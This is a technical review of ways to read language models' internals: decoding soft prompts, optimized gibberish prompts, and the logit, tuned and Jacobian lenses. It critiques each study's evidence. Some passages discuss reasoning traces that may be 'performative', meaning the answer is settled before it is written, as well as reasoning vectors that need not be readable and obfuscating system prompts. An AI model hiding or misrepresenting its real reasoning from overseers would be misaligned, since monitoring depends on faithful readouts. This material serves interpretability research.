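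*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using the same property defensively, by turning a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) into a soft prompt. The chatbot behaves as before, but someone who obtains the vectors can't easily recover the wording.

### Rewarding readable text

An obvious remedy is to reward readability during training. One could look for vectors that maximize

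$$\Pr(D \mid p) \times \Pr(\text{proj}(p))$$

where the first factor measures how well the vectors $p$ produce the right answers in the dataset $D$, and the second how natural the decoded text is. Khashabi and colleagues predict that this will go wrong. The first factor depends on the vectors and the second only on their nearest tokens, so a disguised prompt can score highly on both. The optimum may be a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the task. They expect the same if the search runs over probabilities of words instead of vectors, since a set of word probabilities amounts to a weighted mixture of embeddings.

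The problem disappears if the decoded tokens themselves have to do the task. The search then covers only strings of real tokens, and nothing is lost in decoding because the text is exactly what the model receives, though it may still make no sense to a person.

Patel and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from scrutability, which is whether a person can understand the decoded text. They use perplexity under GPT-2 XL as a stand-in for scrutability. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so more ordinary text has lower perplexity.

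They got faithfulness by restricting the search to real tokens. Their first method, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector in the background but computes each training step at the nearest token. It didn't help on yes/no questions, where the small model T5 scored 38% both with PEZ and without a prompt, compared with 62% with a soft prompt.

Their second method, RLPrompt, trains a network to write prompts and rewards it for the accuracy they produce. For film reviews, it produced "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. When Patel and colleagues added a small reward for low perplexity, accuracy fell to 71%, and the new prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". With 15-token prompts, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, and the text was mostly "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated, which can easily lower perplexity without making the text clearer.

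The evidence is weaker than Patel and colleagues suggest when they describe this as a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. It comes from a small model, and the prompts with lower perplexity were no easier to understand. The experiment therefore measured how much performance is lost by lowering perplexity, not by making prompts readable.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, got the opposite result with GPT-2 Large. At every step, their method, FluentPrompt, moves each vector along the gradient, adds noise that shrinks over time, and replaces the vector with its nearest token. Adding a fluency term to the loss, which favors likely text, raised the average accuracy of ten-token prompts from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2, from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on AG News.

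The two results can be reconciled. Shi and colleagues tried five weights for the fluency term and report results for the best one, which was the smallest. With that weight, the typical perplexity on SST-2 fell from roughly 900,000 to roughly 19,000, still far from that of normal English. A little pressure towards fluency may keep the search away from useless strings, while stronger pressure starts to reduce accuracy. Their more readable five-token prompts are weak evidence for this. The opening words `Kubrick, "The Shining` had a perplexity of 13 and gave 87.5% accuracy on SST-2, while a prompt built around the word "disappointing" had a perplexity of 4 and gave 84.4%.

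Neither prompt explains the task, and Shi and colleagues found none that did. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. The prompts were on topic, but part of their effect came from evening out language models' tendency to favor certain answer words regardless of the input. Prompts that did this were usually more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.75. "Disappointing" may work because it makes the answer "positive" less likely overall. A reader who took it as a description of film reviews would misunderstand what it does, despite having the exact prompt.

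### Real tokens that still don't read

Without a fluency term, searches over real tokens usually produce gibberish, even when a plain sentence would have the same effect. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts, collected 100 outputs for each from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and searched for other strings that made these outputs as likely as possible. Their search method, GCG, uses gradients to choose candidate replacements for single tokens and keeps those that make the outputs more likely.

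For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned a string with "aerate soil" in the middle of fragments such as "Argaacter" and "két". The distance between this string's effect and the original prompt's was 3.7, where zero means identical. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same outputs, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. When the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses, it changed them into gibberish and ended up closer to the original prompt's effect in about 92% of cases.

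Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the strings more readable. A fluency penalty produced fewer strange tokens, but the version without it matched better in about 70% of the comparisons. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text got rid of many odd characters without clearly changing the match.

Such strings are partly intelligible. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied them in six language models and found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some of the earlier tokens are keywords loosely related to the output, others are fillers that unrelated words can replace, and a few are unnecessary. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, similarly found that one token in each string usually matters far more than the rest, and that this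 token is most often a noun or a punctuation mark.

Reading only the keywords is still risky. In the 2023 experiments, blanking out one of the first six tokens generally changed the output more for an optimized string than for an ordinary prompt. The later studies removed or replaced tokens in other ways and at other positions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

This leaves open whether the search misses a readable prompt with the same effect or no such prompt exists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied a case where one does exist. They instructed a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers contain no references to animals, but they carry statistical traces of the instruction. Hu and colleagues then searched for the prompt that best predicts the numbers.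 They prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited unfiltered data, the original plain-English instruction is the unique best answer.

They ran each method 20 times, five times for each of four animals. In the table, GBDA adjusts probabilities for the tokens at each position. The last column shows how often the model named the animal as its favorite when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | Prompts naming the animal | Model prefers the animal |
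|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG with fluency term | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GBDA with fluency term | 0.558 | 0 of 20 | 8% |

GCG and GBDA closed 47% and 63%, respectively, of the gap between no prompt and the original instruction, but the prompts they found were gibberish. Adding fluency terms made the text more natural but erased nearly all of this gain, or more than all of it. Readability and performance don't conflict in principle here, since the original instruction is better on both, but the searches failed to find it. Soft prompts did carry the information, since Hu and colleagues identified 18 of 20 animals correctly by training a soft prompt and having the model put it into words.

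The table also shows the danger of judging a prompt by a single task. The gibberish predicted the numbers fairly well but hardly gave the model any preference for the animal. It captured something about the numbers without reproducing the instruction behind them. Several of the searches did find prompts related to the instruction when they used other data, where the responses openly reflected it.

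Other soft prompts may have no readable equivalent. Zhang and colleagues studied one that improves a 20-billion-weight model's mathematics. It closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's word-by-word predictions and those of the more highly trained version it was imitating. The soft prompt made tokens such as "?", "But" and "Check" more likely, and the model began to question its intermediate results instead of moving on. Written instructions to check and verify its work described this behavior accurately but closed at most 2.1% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried only a limited set of instructions, so a better wording could exist.

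## Reading intermediate states with the logit lens and the tuned lens

A soft prompt's nearest tokens describe its vectors before the model processes them. To see how the model transforms its input, researchers read the residual stream at later layers. The logit lens decodes an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the final layer. The tuned lens first translates the activation into the form used at the final layer. Researchers can compare either readout with the model's eventual output.

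### Stopping the model early

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the model's scores for the next token depend on an intermediate activation $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$ at this position, and $L$ is the number of layers. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show, the logit lens amounts to setting all the later contributions to zero:

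$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

No layers follow the last one, so its readout is exactly the model's output. The logit lens dates from 2020 and needs no training. In GPT-2, its readouts approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer, but some predictions settle much sooner than others. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a 12-layer model in which "Lincoln" ranks first after "Abraham" from the first layer on, while in another sentence "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh layer.

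Setting the later layers' contributions to zero does little harm if those layers only sharpen an existing prediction, but a lot if they also move information from one direction to another. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates, so that "spider" lies along the same direction in layer 10 as in layer 30. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees this. A layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and only the last few layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

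A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the residual stream has two dimensions, and there is no normalization. The unembedding matrix scores "spider" by the first coordinate and "ant" by the second. An earlier layer stores the same information a quarter turn counterclockwise, with "spider" along (0, 1) and "ant" along (−1, 0). An activation with two units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant" is then

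$$h = 2\,(0, 1) + 0.5\,(-1, 0) = (-0.5,\; 2)$$

| | Vector | "spider" score | "ant" score | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the earlier layer | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 2 | "ant" (92%) |
| Model's output | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | "spider" (82%) |

The later layers turn the vector back by adding (2.5, −1.5), which the logit lens leaves out. The earlier layer already contained all the information, and the readout is wrong only because it uses the wrong coordinates. It gives the wrong token a higher probability than the model gives the right one.

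Real models don't usually make such clean turns, but Belrose and colleagues found that their coordinates do drift. Each layer adds to what is already there, so information stays in place by default, which is probably why the logit lens works at all. To measure the drift, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer of Pythia 12B, which describes how much the activations vary in different directions. Matrices from layers further apart were less similar. Two dimensions with very large variance, which first appear at layer 4, accounted for much of the difference, but a smooth drift remained without them. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the last.

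Covariance is an indirect measure, since it also changes when layers add new content without moving the old.

### Learning a translation for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for two things. Later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the text, in which case replacing their contribution with zero distorts every readout in the same way. A constant vector $b_\ell$ takes the place of that average contribution. A matrix $A_\ell$ then handles the change of coordinates:

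$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the example above, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ with $b_\ell = 0$ turns (−0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5) and so recovers "spider". In a real model nobody knows the right matrix, so Belrose and colleagues train it, along with $b_\ell$, to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction:

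$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}(x) \,\|\, p_\ell(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $p_{\text{final}}(x)$ is the model's output distribution for a text $x$, and $p_\ell(x)$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. The model stays frozen during training. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on eight GPUs. A fine-tuned model may not need new lenses. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as lenses trained on Vicuna itself.

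The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues argue that training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned. But the lens can still produce an answer before the model has computed it. If an early activation contains information that usually leads to a certain answer, the loss rewards mapping that information straight to the answer, even if the model needs ten more layers to get there. Gurnee and colleagues criticize the tuned lens for skipping intermediate steps in this way.

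The tuned lens's map is fitted to activations from ordinary text, so even if it fits those well, it may not suit optimized vectors, steering vectors or any other vectors that no text produces.

To check whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. It measures the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$, which turns activations into predictions:

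$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h_{-v})\big) \Big]$$

Here $h_{-v}$ is the activation with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average. The method searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then removed each of these directions from the model's activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed.

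At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. None of the directions tested had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, so the lens was not using information that the model ignores, as a trained probe might. The reverse holds less well, because even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model.

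A lens could depend on the right directions and still decode them into the wrong words. A second test by Belrose and colleagues comes closer to checking for this. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the activation's component in the ten most influential directions with the same component from another text, then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted. The shifts were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, but they were least alike in the early layers. The evidence for the tuned lens's words is therefore weakest where the logit lens most needs correcting.

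### How the failures look

In early layers, the usual symptom is noise. *Darkness Visible* reports how often the top token at each layer was the word that actually came next, over about 205,000 tokens of text:

| Activation read | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
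| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 12 (the last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens does better than the logit lens everywhere except after the final layer, where the two agree by construction. But part of its lead in the early layers may not come from reading the activation. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, so a method that ignored the activation and always returned "the" would be right about that often on such text. The tuned lens does no better than this at the token embedding.

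A correct word in a middle layer does not prove that the model had found the answer. In the same data, the tuned lens ranked the right word first at some layer for 47% of the tokens, but the model's final prediction was right for only 39%. The model may have dropped some correct predictions in later layers, but reading twelve layers also gives the lens many chances to be right by luck.

**The logit lens fails almost completely on some models.** In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and a variant that keeps the last layer in the calculation only partly solved the problem. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. This failure is easy to miss because a readout full of words from the prompt looks relevant. Weight tying may contribute, since an embedding scores highly against itself, but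 it can't be sufficient, because GPT-2 also ties its weights and its early readouts almost never show the input token.

A third failure is bias towards certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by comparing each token's average probability over many texts under the lens with its average in the model's output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits. A gap of 4 bits means that the tokens the model favors get, on a geometric average, only a sixteenth of the probability they should. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removes most of this bias. The logit lens's bias makes the same words turn up for unrelated texts, so decoding a few such texts is a quick way to detect it.

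Whether this matters depends on who or what uses the readout. Liu and colleagues used both lenses to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and the two worked about equally well. On trivia questions, the accuracy of the predictions differed by less than half a percentage point for each Llama model. Unlike a person reading the top five tokens, a classifier can learn to allow for a lens's distortions, because they are the same in every training example.

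The choice of lens may also matter little when the analysis only compares two fixed answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares a positive and a negative single-token label across layers, and its results hardly changed when a tuned lens replaced the logit lens. This was an exploratory check on 100 prompts with one random seed. A distortion that raises or lowers both labels' scores equally would cancel out, though it could still ruin an open-ended list of words.

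### Frequent tokens in early layers

The two lenses can also give opposite pictures of the same activations. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as these models continued passages from Wikipedia. They sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, other tokens had replaced about 80% of these early ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models guess first and refine later, because the early layers have little context and so favor words that are likely in any text.

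This pattern disappears with the logit lens. In the early layers, most of the top-ranked tokens came from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues don't take this as evidence of what the model is doing, and they are probably right. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the thousand most common, so a nearly random readout would almost always pick one of them.

The tuned lens could produce its own pattern too. Suppose that a lens gets no usable information from an early layer, so that it has to give the same distribution $q$ for every text. Its training loss is then

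$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \text{constant} - \sum_t \bar{p}(t) \log q(t)$$

where $p_x$ is the model's final distribution for text $x$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions over all texts. The loss is lowest when $q = \bar{p}$. So a lens that reads nothing would return the most common token every time, and the guess would come from the lens, not from the model.

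Gupta and colleagues give three arguments that the model is responsible. First, they compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's output, and the two matched closely. The tuned lens therefore doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored the intermediate state and always output the model's average probabilities would match perfectly, so this result can't show whether the model or the lens is responsible.

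They also argue that a flaw in the training loss would affect every layer, while common tokens dominate only the early ones. This doesn't settle the matter either, because later activations contain more information that the lens can use, so it would rely less on the average there.

The third argument is stronger because it rests on a new experiment. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about the same weight as a much rarer word. If the lens were only reproducing averages from its training, "the" should have become much less likely, but it remained the second most common top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This is evidence that the activations favor "the". However, they reduced the weight of only one word. Words with similar directions in the unembedding matrix tend to become more or less likely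 together, so training on the other common words may have kept "the" likely too.

A simpler test would be to apply the lens to the average activation of an early layer. If this produced the same common tokens as real texts do, those tokens would carry no information about any particular text. Until someone runs this test, readers should treat "the" in an early tuned-lens readout as the default result and look for departures from it.

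Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for what the lens shows in the middle layers. On multiple-choice tasks, the permitted answers (such as A, B, C and D) first rise to the top of the readout together, and one of them takes first place only in later layers. To test this without a lens, they took the activation at the answer position from a task about film reviews and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. In three of the four models, the switch happened where the tuned lens had predicted. In Llama3-8B, the lens predicted it too late, partly because near misses such as "neutral" kept the exact answers from filling the top ranks.

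### When two readouts agree

Agreement between different readouts on the same word does not necessarily confirm that the word is right. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on such agreement to study when a model settles on an answer while it writes out its reasoning. After each step, they used the logit lens to get the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as having settled if this was above 30%. By this measure, the answer appeared inside the model and in its text at the same time in only 62% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven sets of problems.

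That conclusion depends on the lens, so Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model put the activation's content into words, then lets the model continue. Over 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed on whether the answer was present in 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the other steps, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. Only the logit lens found it in 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at final layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but rarely shows an answer that isn't there.

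A lens that never found the answer could also produce the figures for the middle layers, because it would agree with Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes found nothing. If Patchscopes found the answer in 24.4% of steps, such a lens would score exactly 75.6% agreement, and it would be alone in finding the answer in 0.0% of steps. This may be close to what happens at middle depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability took place in the last 13% of the layers on most tasks. An agreement rate means little without the number of cases in which both methods found the answer.

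A cautious lens can push the average in either direction, so its errors don't make the study's main result a lower bound, although Li and colleagues suggest they do. The text looks better synchronized than it is if the lens misses an answer that the model has reached but not yet written, and worse if the lens misses one after the model has written it.

Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses and found that they agreed with the logit lens in at least 99.2% of cases. This agreement is limited evidence that the readings are right, because both lenses score the same activation with the same unembedding matrix. If the model represents an answer in a way that doesn't yet point towards any one token, or spreads it over several tokens, both are likely to miss it. Patchscopes differs more, since the activation passes through further layers first, but those layers belong to the same model and end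 in the same matrix. Agreement between the lenses can rule out some errors, such as a badly fitted map, but not those that come from reading everything as a score for single tokens.

An example from Li and colleagues shows such an error. While computing the minimum of an expression, Qwen2.5-14B derived an inequality ending in 16, the answer. The logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for mathematical derivations the lens may detect the choice of an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

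An intervention is more independent than another readout. Li and colleagues took the direction $d$ that the unembedding matrix assigns to the answer token and changed the activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

They then checked whether the model's answer switched between right and wrong. It switched most often in a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in 55% of 20 cases. On difficult science questions, it switched in 10% or fewer for every model. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the answer's component, but they tried values up to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At $\alpha = 10$, the component becomes nine times as large and points the other way. In some cases the model then produced only repeated fragments of the answer word. The experiment confirms that the direction matters for writing the word, which is almost true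 by definition. It is weaker evidence that the answer was already settled when it first appeared in the lens's output.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models reason by feeding the last layer's activation back in as the next input after each step, without choosing a token. The logit lens has an advantage here because an activation from the last layer needs no change of coordinates. But the model never has to turn these vectors into words, so they don't have to be readable.

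*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 Small and on Llama-3.2-1B, with six reasoning vectors per problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the answers depended on the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when forced to answer without them. Even a sensible-looking chain of reasoning decoded there would describe vectors that the answer didn't depend on. They therefore restricted the rest of their work to arithmetic problems, where the models did need the vectors.

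In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find her total time. In Coconut with GPT-2, "30" ranked first at one reasoning step, "40" at a later one and "70", the correct total, at the end. To see how common this was, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each step for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the results that depend on it. They found one in 65% of the problems this model answered correctly, and in 93% when the search could also use numbers from the question. The other three models stored mostly intermediate results. The search succeeded for 65% to 71% of their correct answers with the question's numbers, but only 8% to 17% without them.

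With ten tokens at each of several steps, a search has many chances to match a solution by coincidence. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. This control is a little too easy to pass, though, because the correct solution uses numbers from the question, which the search already has, while solutions to other problems mostly use different numbers. Wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers would be a fairer comparison.

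Their second test avoids this problem and doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. It uses a proposed calculation for each step, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should. If Carmen had solved four crosswords, for instance, "30" should become "40". For Coconut with GPT-2, the whole chain passed in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step needed only one successful change out of three, and in 67% when each step needed all three. The chain passed up to 62 percentage points less often when the model's answer was wrong. Coconut with Llama did up to 49 points worse than with GPT-2, even though Llama is the larger model.

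This is better evidence than a list of plausible numbers, because the readout has to predict something. It shows that the vectors carry the results of the right calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that it doesn't show that the model uses those results to reach its answer. Showing that would require changing the vectors.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens to look for intermediate values in CODI as it repeatedly applies a polynomial, and plots the probability of the correct value averaged over all layers. This average could be low even when the value is clear in the last few layers, because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers.

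The good results for arithmetic may also depend on how the models learned. Coconut and CODI both train on written solutions, and Coconut replaces the written steps one at a time with vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projecting vectors onto the vocabulary may not work for models that learn to reason in vectors during their initial training, without written steps to imitate.

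## Reading by average effect on later output

The tuned lens learns to predict the output that usually follows an activation. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to estimate how the model's output would change if the activation changed slightly. It labels a direction with the words that the direction makes more likely, on average over many texts, either immediately or later in the text.

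### From a small change to a ranked list

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the last layer's activation at position $t'$. If a small vector $\delta$ is added to the first, the second shifts by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

This matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, it has 4,096 rows and columns. Each entry measures how much one number at the end changes per unit of change in one number at layer $\ell$. Attention carries information forward, so a change at one position also affects later positions. Every pair of positions with $t' \geq t$ therefore has its own Jacobian.

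A single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it makes of the concept in one text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The readout then treats $J_\ell$ as a stand-in for all the remaining layers:

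$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. In the small example with "spider" and "ant", where the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, the derivative is that rotation, so this method would recover "spider" without any training.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction, or lens vector, for one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score as the inner product of the activation with the token's lens vector, divided by a scale that is the same for every token. Changing the activation's length therefore doesn't change the order of the list. The length of a lens vector does matter, because a token with a long one gets extreme scores from many activations and can top the list without being especially relevant.

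The derivative describes small changes, but the readout multiplies it by the whole activation, which is not small. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the Jacobian as the best linear approximation near a given activation and analyzes the bias that arises further away. We can't tell from the formula alone how much this bias matters for a particular word, so the case for the lens depends on experiments.

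### France or Paris

Suppose an activation contains a number $f$, which is 1 if the text is about France and 0 if it isn't. The later layers pass $f$ on to the score for "France". They also look up the capital, adding 2 to the score for "Paris" whenever $f$ is above 0.5.

| Method | Effect of $f$ on "France" | Effect of $f$ on "Paris" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to texts with $f = 0$ and $f = 1$ | 1 | 2 | "Paris" |
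| Derivative at $f = 0$ or $f = 1$ | 1 | 0 | "France" |

The fitted line compares texts about France with texts that aren't, so it includes whatever the model later computes. The derivative measures the effect of adding a little more "France". That isn't enough to cross the threshold, so the lookup doesn't change and the derivative picks up only "France". A researcher Anthropic invited to publicly review the paper gives essentially this explanation for why the lens does better than a fitted map.

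The advantage isn't guaranteed. If the later layers raised "Paris" in proportion to $f$, the derivative would report "Paris" too. A result called Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues cite for another purpose, makes the condition more precise. For a vector $x$ with a Gaussian distribution, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x - \mu)\big]$$

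The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of a least-squares fit. If activations were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, the two methods would agree. The contrast between France and Paris therefore occurs only when activations cluster, as $f$ does at 0 and 1.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

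### The three lenses on the same prompts

In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare the lenses, the answer is "red" and Mars is a necessary intermediate step. From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared lower in its list, if at all.

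A systematic comparison used six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They cover two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, planned rhymes and typos. A lens recovers the word at $k$ if the word is among its top $k$ tokens at one or more layers. The overall score combines results for many values of $k$, and a lens that always ranked the word first would score 1.

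The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets the next token is a period or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the output was unlikely to do well. The comparison with the logit lens is more informative because the logit lens wasn't trained for a different goal.

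These scores measure how often a lens finds a word known to be relevant, and they don't count irrelevant words. Searching every layer is fair when comparing lenses, but it gives little evidence of how far to trust a word that appears at one layer of a new text.

On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swapping two words along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude. Barez and colleagues describe the two older lenses as decoding tools that are of little use for interventions. But removing the older lenses' directions still had about half the effect, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

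The Jacobian lens came last at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it did worse than even the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the directions that best predict an answer need not be the ones that produce it.

**Their comparison also strengthens the suspicion that when tuned lenses return common words such as "the" in early layers, those words come from the lens.** In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. When they removed the lens's constant vector $b_\ell$, its readouts became nearly identical to the logit lens's. So the tuned lens predicted better at these depths because it added the same vector to every activation, whatever the text. Gupta and colleagues studied other models, so the same may not hold for their results.

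Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens, unlike the logit lens, has to be fitted. Fitting can take little data, since a lens fitted on ten texts beat both older lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Much of the gain over the logit lens seems to come from counting effects on later positions. The invited reviewer points out that versions restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although Gurnee's team found them clearer on inspection in some middle layers.

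A small independent trial shows the same pattern. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34, and "spider" words ranked first from layer 22 to 24 before "legs" and "claws" replaced them. In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. The trial used one prompt with an answer known in advance, so it illustrates the difference between the lenses but does not measure it.

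### How much of a concept the lens can read

To test whether the model uses the directions behind the words, Gurnee and colleagues first built concept vectors without the lens. They asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then searched for the combination of 16 lens vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to each concept vector. This combination, the readable part of the concept vector, accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

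They next told the model to think of, say, a sport and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item from the same category. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's top five outputs.

| What they exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| Readable parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the two concept vectors | 5% |
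| Remainders, with the relevant lens coordinates held at their normal values | 0% |

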